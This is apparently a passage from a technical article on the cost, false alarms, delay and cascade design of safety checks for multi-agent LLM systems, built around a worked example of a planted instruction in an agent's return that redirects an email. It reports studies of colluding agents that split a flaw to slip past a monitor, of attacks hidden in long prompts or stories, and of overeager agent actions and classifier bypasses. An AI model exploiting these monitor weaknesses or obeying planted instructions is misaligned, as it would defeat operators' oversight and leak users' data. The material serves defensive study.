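The charter results depend on unusually good charters. A language model wrote most of them from each benchmark's documentation and from sample cases that were not in the test. The ACIArena charters prohibit the kinds of harm that ACIArena tests for, including disclosure of the benchmark's invented private identities. For AgentLeak, a program filled in the permitted and forbidden data fields for every case. The tests therefore show how well MAS-Guard enforces a policy that is already correct. The copper system's owner would have to foresee that the firm's trading plans might reach the researcher and write a rule against it.

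On harmless tasks, overall success fell from 50.0% to 48.4% with GPT-5.6-Terra and by about half a point with the other two models. The researchers had decided to accept any result above the lower end of the unguarded system's confidence interval, which allowed a loss of about two points. Some individual benchmarks lost more, such as the notification workflow, where success with GPT-5.6-Terra fell from 65.2% to 61.6%. Nobody was available to confirm actions during the tests, so the system withheld those that needed confirmation. A deployed system would finish some of them, but would have to interrupt someone to ask.

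The paper does not report how much delay or cost the checks add per message. The main comparison cost about $14,000 in computing, but that includes the agents, the judges and all the rival defences. In most of the tests, the time limit was 45 seconds per event. If the checks have not finished by then, MAS-Guard cancels them and lets the event through. An overloaded checker could therefore leave m6 unchecked, even in a system set up to check everything.

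FIDES, which isolates untrusted text, worked better than checking messages on two of the multi-agent tests. It stores the text where the planning model cannot read it and gives that model only a reference. With GPT-5.6-Terra, it reduced attack success to 1.2% on ACIArena and to zero on AgentLeak. But it did not help on TAMAS, and accuracy fell from 81.3% to 49.1% on questions that required reading a retrieved document.

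### Harm that no single message contains

A system can check every message and still miss a harm that exists only in the combination. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) states the condition formally. Let x₁ to x_K be the pieces that agents produce at different steps, let C be the result of putting them together, and let h be 1 for something harmful and 0 for something harmless. The difficult case is

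h(x₁) = … = h(x_K) = 0, but h(C(x₁, …, x_K)) = 1.

Even then, a check on single pieces could pick out harmless ones if they look different from normal traffic. It fails when the pieces are harmless and the check cannot distinguish them from normal traffic.

This can happen without an attacker. Suppose the copper system's researcher belongs to a vendor. The orchestrator asks it for current copper prices in one message, November transport costs in another, and a list of buyers in a third. No single message reveals the planned sale, but anyone who reads all three could guess it.

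The collusion test in ORBIT shows the same limit. The monitor stepped in repeatedly when one compromised agent inserted a complete flaw, but found almost nothing to block when two agents each contributed half. Making the monitor stricter would probably not help much, since neither half was a flaw on its own.

Hagag and colleagues gave the guardian a separate log for each agent, so it never received the two colluding agents' work together. Its failure therefore does not show that history is unhelpful. A check on collusion has to cover both agents or inspect the finished product that contains both contributions. Gosmar and Dahl argue that a passive reader with access to all traffic is well placed to do this, though they did not test it on colluding agents.

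### What a check gains and loses by reading the history

Checking each message together with everything before it takes more work as the conversation grows. If all n messages have the same length, the checker reads n(n + 1)/2 message-lengths of text, compared with n if it reads each message on its own. That is 36 instead of 8 for the copper task, and about 500,000 instead of 1,000 for a conversation of a thousand messages. A checker that can reuse its earlier computation avoids part of this work.

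Designers can limit the history instead. MAS-Guard's local checks keep at most the latest 16 messages. In a longer task, the user's original request could drop out of this history, and the check would lose the best evidence of what the user had authorised.

Checking conversation history also creates new false alarms. Gosmar and Dahl ran a simple check for suspicious patterns, such as repeated probing and sudden bursts of messages, on 100 synthetic conversations. It flagged 40 of the 50 hostile ones but also 25 of the 50 harmless ones. All 25 contained legitimate repeated questions, which the check could not tell from probing because it did not look at content.

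Checks that do read the content can make similar mistakes. Kachuee and colleagues tested AgentDoG, a model that judges an agent's whole run so far, as a rival defence. With GPT-5.6-Terra, it cut success on harmless tasks from 50.0% to 25.5%. In one case it blocked a harmless web search for the name of the Zodiac killer. A later version blocked an internal message containing the results of an authorised database query, so the notification agent sent an email saying that the data were unavailable. But AgentDoG uses a much smaller model than MAS-Guard, so its poor results may have little to do with judging the whole run.

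ORBIT offers a fairer comparison because its monitor and guardian used the same model and threshold. Both held the compromised agent to 12%, and the guardian made 31 false blocks while the monitor made 27. One agent's history made no clear difference.

Long transcripts can also make a language model less accurate. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), models had to keep track of a changing state over 100 turns. Their accuracy collapsed within about twenty turns when they saw the full history, but held when they were given a verified summary of the current state. The models were doing tasks rather than checking other agents, but a checker that has to remember which recipients the user approved faces a similar problem. It might do better with a short record of those recipients than with the whole conversation.

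Another concern is that the agents under inspection write most of the history. If the orchestrator remarks in an earlier message that the firm always archives its summaries, a check on m6 may accept the second address as normal. Anthropic withholds the agent's own prose from its classifier for this reason. It is much less clear how often such remarks change a checker's verdict. The ORBIT result is mildly reassuring, though 50 cases with fixed attack texts cannot settle the question. The compromised agents had instructions to make their changes look like ordinary development work, and the guardian, which read everything they wrote, did no worse than the monitor.

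*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) avoids relying on the agent's account in another way. Its monitor turns a run into a graph of the agent's actions and their order, and fixed algorithms search the graph for signs that the agent is drifting off course. The check runs before each action and always gives the same verdict on the same graph. However, it was built for programming agents that drift off course, and a graph of actions would not distinguish an email to the archive address from any other email unless it included the recipient.

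## When a check is worth its cost

Every check costs money, takes time, and can raise a false alarm. To decide whether a check is worthwhile, an operator has to weigh these drawbacks against the loss it prevents. The first step is to work out how many checks there will be.

### Counting outputs and inputs

In the copper task every message has one receiver, so eight outputs become eight inputs. When agents broadcast, each output becomes several inputs. Suppose ten agents debate for five rounds, and in each round every agent sends one message to the other nine. They send 10 × 5 = 50 outputs, which become 50 × 9 = 450 inputs. In general, N agents debating for R rounds produce NR outputs and NR(N − 1) inputs. At an invented price of $0.002 per check, checking the outputs costs $0.10 per debate and checking the inputs costs $0.90.

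Checking at the receivers costs an extra $0.80, but each verdict can take the receiver's permissions into account. A check at the sender has to apply one standard to all nine copies of a message. If that standard is strict enough for the one agent that can send email, it also stops messages that the others could safely read. Grouping the receivers by permissions costs less than checking each one separately. With one agent that can send email and nine that can only write text, each message needs at most two verdicts, which makes at most 100 checks instead of 450.

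Rereading the conversation so far at every check multiplies the work again. With one check per message, checking n messages means reading n(n + 1)/2 message-lengths of text, which grows roughly with the square of n. In the debate, 50 checks at the sender would cover 1,275 message-lengths, and 450 checks at the receivers would cover 11,475.

Caching lowers this bill. A provider can store the computation for text that a model has already processed and charge less when the model reads it again. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, a study of checks on coding agents, write the discount as a multiplier α on the price of cached input. If all messages have the same length and each check pays full price only for the newest one, the total price in message-lengths is

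n + α · n(n − 1)/2

With an illustrative α of 0.1, caching reduces the reading needed to check a 1,000-message conversation from 500,500 message-lengths to the equivalent of 50,950. The second term still grows with the square of the number of messages, and it exceeds the first after 21 messages. A checker that keeps only the latest 16 messages would read 15,880 message-lengths without caching. A cache would help it little, because caching works only while the beginning of the text stays the same, and here the beginning changes as old messages are dropped.

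Zou and colleagues measured how much checking every step adds to the cost of a run. Their agents tried to fix 500 real software bugs. At each step, the agent proposed three possible actions and a verifier chose one. When the agent's own model was the verifier, a run cost 3.35 times as much as an unchecked run with one agent model and 3.99 times as much with another. With a small local verifier, which the researchers counted as free to run, the multiples were 2.26 and 2.03. The difference suggests that scoring by a full-size model added one to two times the cost of an unchecked run. When the small verifier intervened in fewer than 4% of steps, the multiples fell to 1.09 and 1.13, and the agents fixed at least as many bugs. These checks were for quality, and a guardrail that judges one action instead of three should cost less.

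### How false alarms add up

If a check has a false alarm rate f and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n harmless messages is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on tool calls for its Claude Code classifier. At that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 3% for the eight messages of the copper task, 33% for 100 checks and 98% for 1,000. In the ten-agent debate, it is 18% for checks at the sender and 84% for checks at the receivers. The 84% figure is probably too high, because nine checks on copies of the same text will tend to make the same mistake. The expected number of false alarms, f × n, is the same whether or not the checks make mistakes independently. It is 0.2 per debate at the sender and 1.8 at the receivers.

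Even an accurate check can raise mostly false alarms when harmful messages are rare. Suppose 100 of a million messages are harmful and the check catches 83% of them, which is Anthropic's figure for overreaching tool calls. If it also flags about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless messages, only 83 of roughly 4,083 alarms are real, or about 2%.

This share is the check's *precision*. With p for the chance that a message is harmful and d for the detection rate, it is

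precision = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

People who look only at d and f tend to expect far more of the alarms to be real than actually are, an error called the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as monitors, sets a minimum precision of 70% for an informative monitor and assumes that 8% of cases are harmful. If only one message in 10,000 were harmful, a check that catches 83% of harmful messages would reach 70% precision only if it raised no more than one false alarm in about 28,000 harmless messages.

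Published tests usually hide this problem because their test sets contain so many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples in eleven evaluations. They then tested their own detectors on records of finished agent sessions. One detector ranked a hijacked session above a harmless one 88% of the time, but at its working threshold it caught 77% of hijacked sessions and flagged 19% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise about twelve false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, only about one alert in 250 would be true.

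The detector's precision also depends on the kind of harmless traffic it sees. At the same 2% attack rate, precision was 11.7% when the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all chosen to look suspicious. An operator whose agents constantly discuss security should expect precision closer to 3.9%.

In *StepShield* (2026), a language model judge caught 95.4% of the test cases that involved a rogue agent, with a false alarm rate of 5.6%. Rogue cases made up 8.1% of the test set, so about 60% of the judge's alerts were real. If only one case in 10,000 were rogue, the same rates would mean that about one alert in 590 was real, and no operator could investigate all the alerts by hand. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends choosing the threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle. That is sensible when people read the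 alerts, but it doesn't settle whether the check is worth running.

### The break-even rule

A check whose alarms are 98% false can still be worth having if false alarms are cheap and harm is expensive. Let L be the loss from a harmful message that nobody stops, c the price of one check and H the cost of one false alarm. Without a check, the expected loss per message is p·L. With a check, the operator always pays c, still suffers the loss when the check misses, and pays H when it flags a harmless message:

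c + p·(1 − d)·L + (1 − p)·f·H

The check pays when this total is less than p·L. Subtracting p·(1 − d)·L from both sides gives

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·H

The left side is the average loss the check prevents, and the right side is the cost of the check and its false alarms. With p = 1/10,000, d = 0.83, f = 0.4%, and invented prices of $0.002 for c and $0.50 for H, the right side is about $0.004. Dividing by p·d gives a break-even loss of about $48. If a harmful message would cost less than that, the operator is better off not checking.

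The next table repeats this example with different inputs. The last row uses the false alarm and detection rates that Gosmar and Dahl measured for Gemma 4 on their synthetic messages.

| Change to the example | Break-even loss |
|---|---|
| none | $48 |
| the check is free | $24 |
| one message in 1,000 is harmful | $5 |
| a false alarm costs $20 | $988 |
| 11.4% false alarms, 84% detection | $704 |

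Even a free check has a break-even loss of $24, because half the cost in this example comes from false alarms. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging users on most plans for the classifier's tokens, which removes most of c for them but leaves H.

H depends mainly on what happens after an alarm. In Claude Code a false alarm usually leads to one retry, because the agent receives the refusal and tries another approach. H is higher when the alarm goes to a person, and reviewing alarms also makes that person worse at catching real problems. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through permission prompts, one of which it had replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An operator who sends every alarm to the same reviewer should therefore expect d to fall as false alarms accumulate.

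The rule also works for choosing between two checks. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) derives a similar condition for a chain of agents. A more expensive check is worth using only if its extra cost is no more than the product of four factors: the loss, the chance that the incoming work is wrong, the improvement in the detection rate, and the chance that the receiver does not add an error of its own. The last factor is included because catching an inherited error achieves little if the receiver then makes another. The condition has no term for false alarms.

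Suppose a better check costs $0.02 instead of $0.002 and catches 95% instead of 83%, with the same false alarms. Ignoring the receiver's own errors, the upgrade is worth its cost only if the loss exceeds $0.018 / (0.0001 × 0.12), or $1,500, whereas the first check was already worth its cost at a loss of $48.

A check also stops being worth its cost when the possible loss is too large, because the agent can decline to act. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) shows that a check is wasted if none of its possible results would make acting worthwhile. Suppose that not sending the copper email costs $5. A clean verdict lowers the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.7 in 100,000, so sending the email after a clean verdict makes sense only if the possible loss is below about $293,000. Above that, the system should not send the email even after a clean verdict from this check,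 so paying for the check gains nothing.

### Three messages in the copper task

The danger in m3, the researcher's return, is the planted line about the archive address. Suppose one return in 1,000 contains such a line and the orchestrator obeys one in ten, so p is 1/10,000. If leaking the November sale would cost the firm $5,000, the check prevents an average loss of about $0.42 per message and costs $0.004. Even if these guesses overstate the benefit by a factor of fifty, the check would still save more than it costs.

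The analyst's m5 poses a different danger because it labels the monthly price change as weekly. Such mistakes may be much more common than planted instructions, but a detector for planted text has a d of zero against them, so no loss is large enough to justify using it to catch them. The operator would need another check, perhaps one that recalculates the figures.

The check on m6, the delegation to the mailer, comes after the check on m3. If both look for the archive address and their misses are independent, the first check leaves only 17% of the harmful cases for the second to find, so the second check's break-even loss is higher.

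| Message and check | p | d | c | f | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m3, detector for planted text | 1 in 10,000 | 83% | $0.002 | 0.4% | $48 |
| m5, the same detector | 1 in 100 | 0% | $0.002 | 0.4% | none |
| m5, recalculation | 1 in 100 | 60% | $0.02 | 2% | $5 |
| m6, a second detector after m3 | 1.7 in 100,000 | 83% | $0.002 | 0.4% | $283 |

H is $0.50 throughout. All the inputs except the 83% and the 0.4% are invented. The second detector is still worth its cost when the loss is $5,000. But if it is the same model with the same instructions, it may miss exactly what the first one missed and add only false alarms. A line of code that compares the recipients in m6 with the address in m1 would be a better second check, because it costs almost nothing and fails for different reasons. It would also catch an address that the orchestrator invented, which a check on m3 cannot do.

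### Where the rule misleads

The weakest input is p. Abbasi and colleagues describe the share of hijacked sessions in real use as small and unknown, and seeing no incidents does not show that it is zero. As a rough guide, finding no harm in n randomly chosen messages shows only that p is below 3/n. An operator would have to read 30,000 such messages reliably and find no harm before relying on a p below 1 in 10,000. Attackers can also change p once they learn that a system is worth attacking.

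An operator can avoid estimating p by running the system with and without the check and counting the bad results. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) does this for agents whose finished work goes through a verifier. It calculates the break-even loss by subtracting the value of any additional correct completions from the added cost, then dividing by the reduction in bad work that gets through. This method works for ordinary errors like the one in m5. But if the harm occurs once in 10,000 messages, the operator would need an enormous trial to measure the reduction.

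The average loss also doesn't show whether losses arrive together. One popular web page with a planted line could reach every copper summary in the same week, and a detector that misses the line once will probably miss it every time. Twelve leaks in a day may have the same average loss as twelve spread over a year, but a firm that can absorb one a month may not survive all twelve at once. Such a firm should spend more on checking than the rule recommends.

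Anand and Singh acknowledge that their results do not automatically extend to correlated failures. For example, they note that a test that runs on the same broken tool as the agent can pass bad work. In the copper task, recalculating m5 from the analyst's own faulty price table would reproduce the error.

The rule also treats each message separately, although stopping an error early protects every later message that would have repeated it. In Anand and Singh's model of a chain, each agent introduces a new error with probability g, and a check catches an inherited error with probability ρ. If m is the share of wrong messages at one step, the share at the next step is

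g + (1 − g)(1 − ρ)m

With g = 2% and no checks, about 64% of messages are wrong after 50 steps. With a check at every step that catches half of the inherited errors, the share settles at about 4%. A perfect check would still leave 2%, because the next agent can make a new error after the check. The model assumes that agents never correct mistakes on their own, and its support comes from theory and simulation, so these percentages don't predict error rates in a real system. But errors can still build up as agents pass them on, so the L for m3 should include the damage done through m6, m8 and anything the agents save for next week.

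### How long checks take

The time a check adds depends almost entirely on the method it uses. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six guardrails on simulated household robots controlled by a language model. The delays in the table are averages over harmless tasks and exclude the time the robot spends planning and moving. The last column gives the share of attacks in which the guardrail never stepped in, with GPT-4o as the robot's planner.

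| Guardrail | How it decides | Delay per task | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | fixed rules on each action | 0.00 s | 80% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard | one call to a trained model | 0.12 to 0.60 s | 33 to 66% |
| RoboGuard | a model writes rules for the scene, code applies them | 7.59 s | 82% |
| MADRA | several models debate the request | 9.72 s | 22% |
| RoboSafe | a model reasons about every action | 22.81 s | 7% |

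The slowest guardrail missed the fewest attacks, but it also stopped 91% of harmless instructions, so its low miss rate has little value. RoboGuard was slow and still missed most attacks, although its replanning prevented some of the harm. Extra time therefore does not reliably improve a guardrail's verdicts. The dangers for robots differ from those for agents that write to each other, but the ranking by speed should apply to both, because it depends on how many model calls each method makes.

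Gosmar and Dahl found the same gap in speed on agent messages. Their text patterns took at most 0.035 milliseconds for 95% of messages, while even the faster of their two language models, Qwen3, averaged 5.6 seconds. They also cite a measurement of 7.2 milliseconds for the protocol that passes messages between agents. Routing messages through a checkpoint therefore adds very little delay, and most of the delay comes from the model that reads them. If a blocking check takes 0.6 seconds, checking all eight messages of the copper task one after another adds about five seconds.

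In the ten-agent debate, the checks within a round can run at the same time, so together they take only as long as the slowest one. But more checks make a slow one more likely. If one check in 100 hangs for several seconds, a round with ten checks at the senders has about a 10% chance of including a slow one, and a round with 90 checks at the receivers has about a 60% chance.

Early checks can also save time when they block something. When Llama Guard read only the text of the request, it ended the task after 2 to 6% of the usual running time on the attacks it caught. When it waited for the robot's plan, it ended the task after 30 to 88%, because the planner had already run.

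### Running a check in parallel

A blocking check adds its whole duration to the task. If the receiver starts work while the check runs, the two together take only as long as the slower one. A 0.6-second check on m2 adds no time if it runs while the researcher spends 40 seconds reading the web.

OpenAI calls what the receiver does in the meantime "speculative work" because the system has to discard it if the check raises an alarm. The waste is usually small. If the interrupted work is worth $0.10 and the check flags 0.4% of messages, the average waste is $0.0004 per message. The danger is that the receiver may do something irreversible before the check finishes. In 0.6 seconds, the researcher might already have typed the remark about November into a search engine.

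The operator can avoid most of this risk by letting the receiver read and write but holding its tool calls until the check finishes. The mailer could then write its email while the check on m6 runs, but could not send it unless m6 passes. If the check flags the message, the system also has to discard everything the receiver wrote after reading it. This arrangement does not suit agents that call a tool immediately, because they would have to wait for the whole check.

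Skipping checks on some messages saves time only if choosing those messages is quick. In *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a related choice, whether an agent can answer without waiting for a helper's message. Their system first had to measure the agent's confidence on every question, including those where it then waited anyway. Skipping saved time only when the share of skipped messages, multiplied by the time saved on each, exceeded the measurement time per question. Skipping text messages saved hundreds of milliseconds per question on average, but skipping directly transferred key-value caches saved far less. For guardrails, if deciding whether to check a message takes half as long as the check itself, the system must skip the check on more than half of the messages to save time.

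## A cheap check on everything and a costly check on what it flags

A *cascade* uses a check to decide which messages need checking. A cheap check reads every message, a costlier one reads only what the cheap one flags, and the system stops a message only if both flag it. If c₁ and c₂ are the prices of the two checks and q is the share of messages the cheap one flags, the average cost per message is

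c₁ + q·c₂

In the ten-agent debate, checking all 450 inputs at $0.002 each cost $0.90. Running a $0.0002 check first, and the costly check only on the 10% it flags, reduces the total to $0.18. If the cheap check costs c₁ per input, the costly one costs c₂, and the cheap check flags a share q of inputs, this cascade costs less than running the costly check on everything as long as q is below 1 − c₁/c₂, which is 90% here. When harmful messages are rare, nearly everything the cheap check flags is a false alarm, so q is roughly its false alarm rate.

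Let d₁ and f₁ be the detection and false alarm rates of the cheap check, and d₂ and f₂ those of the costly check on the messages that reach it. For the whole cascade,

d = d₁·d₂ and f = f₁·f₂

None of these rates can exceed 1, so adding the second check removes false alarms but can only add misses. It clears some harmful messages that the first check caught, and the ones the first check let through never reach it. The marker and pattern searches in AgentLeak found 18% of the leaks in the detector's test, so a cascade that started with them could catch at most 18% of those leaks, however good its second check was. Designers therefore make the first check strict and accept many false alarms from it.

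A cascade reduces cost more than delay. If the cheap check flags 10% of messages and a debate round has ten messages, there is a 65% chance that at least one needs the costly check, in which case the next round has to wait for it.

### The two stages of auto mode

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is a two-stage cascade. For each action it checks, a model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the version Anthropic described in March 2026) decides whether to block the action by answering with a single token, yes or no. It is instructed to "err on the side of blocking". If it answers yes, the model reads the same prompt again with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding.

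Only that instruction changes, so almost all of the second prompt comes from the cache. The saving comes from having the model write one token for most actions and a full chain of reasoning only for flagged ones.

Anthropic measured the filter alone and then the whole cascade on three test sets. The last column follows from the other figures.

| Test set | Size | Error measured | Filter alone | Filter and reasoning | Share of the filter's flags that reasoning cleared |
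|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls from Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | false alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% | 95% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | misses | 6.6% | 17% | 11% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | misses | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4% |

The reasoning stage is very good at removing false alarms, but it more than doubles the misses. The miss rate was measured on 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. With so few actions, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

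In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt to fix this, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

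Suppose the reasoning costs $0.01 each time it runs, and keep the earlier invented figures of $0.50 per false alarm and one harmful item in 10,000. Compared with blocking everything the filter flags, the reasoning stage then saves about four cents per action, mostly by avoiding false alarms, but lets through one more harmful action in about every 96,000 actions. By the break-even rule, blocking everything flagged is better if a harmful action costs more than about $3,800.

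That comparison assumes that every false alarm is equally disruptive, but false alarms become more disruptive as they accumulate. Usually the agent only has to retry once, because it receives the refusal as the tool's result, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. But after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands the decision back to the user, or ends the process if there is no user interface. With the filter alone, a harmless session would reach 20 blocks after about 235 checked actions, compared with about 5,000 with the full cascade.

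Both stages read only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so the agent cannot get an action approved by arguing for it in prose. Adding that prose and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching the overeager actions, and Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is also easier to read. The classifier had its lowest miss rate when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

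### How auto mode compares with people

Anthropic's study also compared its 1,053 paid testers with auto mode. The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while the testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. This is strong evidence that auto mode stops obvious dangers better than routine clicking does. It is weaker evidence about careful reviewers, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose.

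The evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic did not assign the modes at random, so differences in the work could explain part of the gap.

In another test, run by the outside firm Trajectory Labs, none of 720 planted-instruction attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even without permission checks, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop.

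Ambiguous cases are harder. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an 81% miss rate on 128 ambiguous server-administration scenarios, where many risky changes were file edits that skip the classifier. Outside researchers have also bypassed the classifier with attacks designed to do so. The March error rates describe an older version, because Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the code project it protects and added a category of actions, such as sending secrets outside, that it is designed never to approve.

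Companies' own figures are hard to interpret. At Gusto, a software company, about 10% of session transcripts contained a denial, which Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, takes as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the figure would also be 10% if every session were harmless and had only 26 checked actions. Vorwerck also describes a platform engineer at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, who set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. The copper system's owner could use the same rule for the mailer, but would then have to approve every summary by hand.

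Interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode by default from version 2.1.283 onwards, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation for the product. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the software on 12 November, adds that this now applies to every plan, but that sessions started through Anthropic's Agent SDK still begin in manual mode. A developer who builds a system of agents with the SDK therefore has to turn auto mode on to use it.

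### Cascades that guard a single model

Anthropic also uses cascades to stop *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to give answers it should refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares four systems that guard Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The oldest reads questions and answers separately. The next, an *exchange classifier*, reads each answer together with its question, because an answer about "food flavorings" may look harmless until one knows that the user chose the phrase as code for chemicals. The exchange classifier takes more compute, so the researchers put a model about a third of its size in front of a newer exchange classifier.

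In the fourth system, the check that runs on everything is a *linear probe*, a small formula applied to numbers the guarded model already computes. The researchers estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate model.

| System | Computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found by testers | Share of real traffic refused |
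|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier on everything | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counted as serious if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The cascades use far less compute, and testers did not find jailbreaks more often. But the difference between one in 198,000 attempts and five in 569,000 is not statistically significant, so we can't conclude that the probe made the system safer.

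The small-classifier cascade sends about 10% of traffic to the larger model, so with c₂ set to 1, the cost formula gives an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The small classifier accounts for about 77% of that, so making the larger model cheaper would save little. The researchers instead replaced the small classifier with a probe that costs almost nothing. In a month-long trial on real conversations, the probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the larger model, and the system flagged fewer than 1% of those exchanges for refusal.

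The probe system's final score is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier, so a very high probe score can outweigh a classifier that leans towards allowing the exchange. The system can therefore catch some exchanges that would be missed if both checks had to flag them independently. It helps that the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Their scores on jailbreak attempts agreed less than those of two separate classifiers did.

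Google DeepMind's cascade lets the cheap check decide the clear cases alone. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set two thresholds on a probe that looks for requests to help with cyberattacks. Below the lower threshold, the prompt goes through. Above the upper one, the probe blocks it. A language model reads only the prompts in between. If the probe blocks a share a of harmful prompts outright and sends on a share b, and the language model catches a share d₂ of those, the detection rate is

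d = a + b·d₂

The language model can therefore catch borderline attacks that the probe alone might have let through, but it can't clear a harmless prompt that the probe has blocked outright.

The probe and the language model have different weaknesses. The next table compares the researchers' chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a simpler probe that averages its score over the whole prompt.

| Error | Averaging probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
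|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks disguised as part of a story | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

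The averaging probe fails on long prompts because hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens dilute the attack. The chosen probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result. A message that a researcher sends back, such as m3, poses a similar problem on a smaller scale because it may contain one planted sentence among pages of copper prices.

The probe and Flash together had a lower overall error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Because the probe is nearly free, that corresponds to sending Flash about 2% of prompts, if they are of similar length. The error was lowest when Flash received about 8%, which would cost about a twelfth as much as Flash alone. The error bars are wide enough that the ranking could change. The overall error also counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss, so an operator who worries more about misses would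 choose other thresholds.

### When the cheap check is code

Code can also check every action, if it has a plan to compare each one with. In *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a model first turns the user's request into a graph of expected tool calls and records whether each argument should come from the request, a named field in an earlier result, or the free text of an earlier result. Code approves a call if it matches exactly one expected step and every argument has the expected value. All other calls go to a language model, which can approve the call, block it or ask the user.

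This check flags whatever it cannot verify, whether or not it looks harmful. In the copper task, the code could compare the mailer's recipient with the address in m1, and the archive address would fail. But the email's text comes from free prose, so the code has no expected value to compare it with and would send even a good email to the language model.

On harmless tasks, SIEVE called the model an average of 2.05 times per task, compared with 3.60 when the researchers sent it everything, so q was about 57%. Average time fell from 2.74 to 2.07 seconds, and the agents completed 97.5% of tasks either way. But building the graph takes about 2,700 tokens per task, while skipping checks saved about 1,100. A system that checked everything without building a graph would have used slightly fewer tokens than SIEVE, if it worked as well. The researchers made this comparison only on harmless tasks,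 so it doesn't show whether skipping checks lets more attacks through.

SIEVE reduced attack success from 33.1% to 5.9% on AgentLure, a benchmark in which planted instructions look like part of the task. Of the 19 attacks that still succeeded, 17 arrived in handoffs, skills or workflows, which an agent is supposed to follow. In all 19, the user had asked the agent to do whatever an outside document said, and the attacker had replaced the document's real content, so neither check had a trustworthy version to compare with the replacement. The copper system is better placed because its checks can compare the recipient with the one named in m1.

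*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) measured what a reasoning model adds to a check done in code. The code compares each call with a plan in about six millionths of a second, and the model then spends about 3.6 seconds on each call the code flags. The model cleared 23 of 73 harmless calls and one of 238 malicious ones, an email search that the user's own task might have needed.

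Auto mode's reasoning stage clears about 95% of false alarms, compared with 32% for Shavit's model, but it also wrongly clears more correct flags. One likely reason is that Shavit's model keeps a flag unless the call is a necessary step towards the user's goal. Shavit's attacks also came from recordings of an older agent, GPT-4o. When Shavit tried 20 attacks on a newer agent without any defence, none succeeded, so the cascade had no successful attacks to prevent in the live test.

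A cascade can have more than two stages. In *SafeHarness* (2026), rules approve tool calls with a low risk score and block those with a high one, and a judge model reads the rest. If the judge's verdict is uncertain, a third stage prompts a model to check whether the user's request or a planted instruction caused the call. The average cost becomes c₁ + q₁·c₂ + q₂·c₃, where q₁ and q₂ are the shares of all calls that reach the second and third stages.

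### From tool calls and chat to messages

The error rates for these cascades were measured on tool calls or on conversations between a user and a model, not on messages between agents.

| Cascade | Share that reached the costly check | What the tests covered |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | about 8.5% | a coding agent's tool calls |
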